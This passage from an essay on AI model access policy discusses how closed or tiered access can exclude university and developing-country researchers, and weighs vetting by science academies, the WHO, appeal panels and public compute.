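The complaint about exclusion extends beyond small companies to university researchers, who often can't examine the inside of closed models or afford to train large ones themselves. Seger and colleagues list further obstacles in poorer countries, including slow internet connections, little data storage and a shortage of good data. They cite Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who defended open release by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam.

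Tiered access could make this worse. A vaccine researcher at Harvard can easily prove who she is, but an equally qualified researcher at a small laboratory in Kampala may wait months because the company's staff have never heard of the laboratory. Yet that laboratory might be the first to see a new outbreak. Nationality can also matter more than qualifications, as it did when the American order of June 2026 barred all foreigners from Anthropic's best models.

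Companies could rely on national science academies or the World Health Organization to judge who is qualified, and let an outside panel hear appeals. Each additional approver is another one that an attacker could deceive or bribe, so the panel would need to check the approvers as well as the applicants. Public compute could help with the cost, but only if foreign researchers can apply for it.
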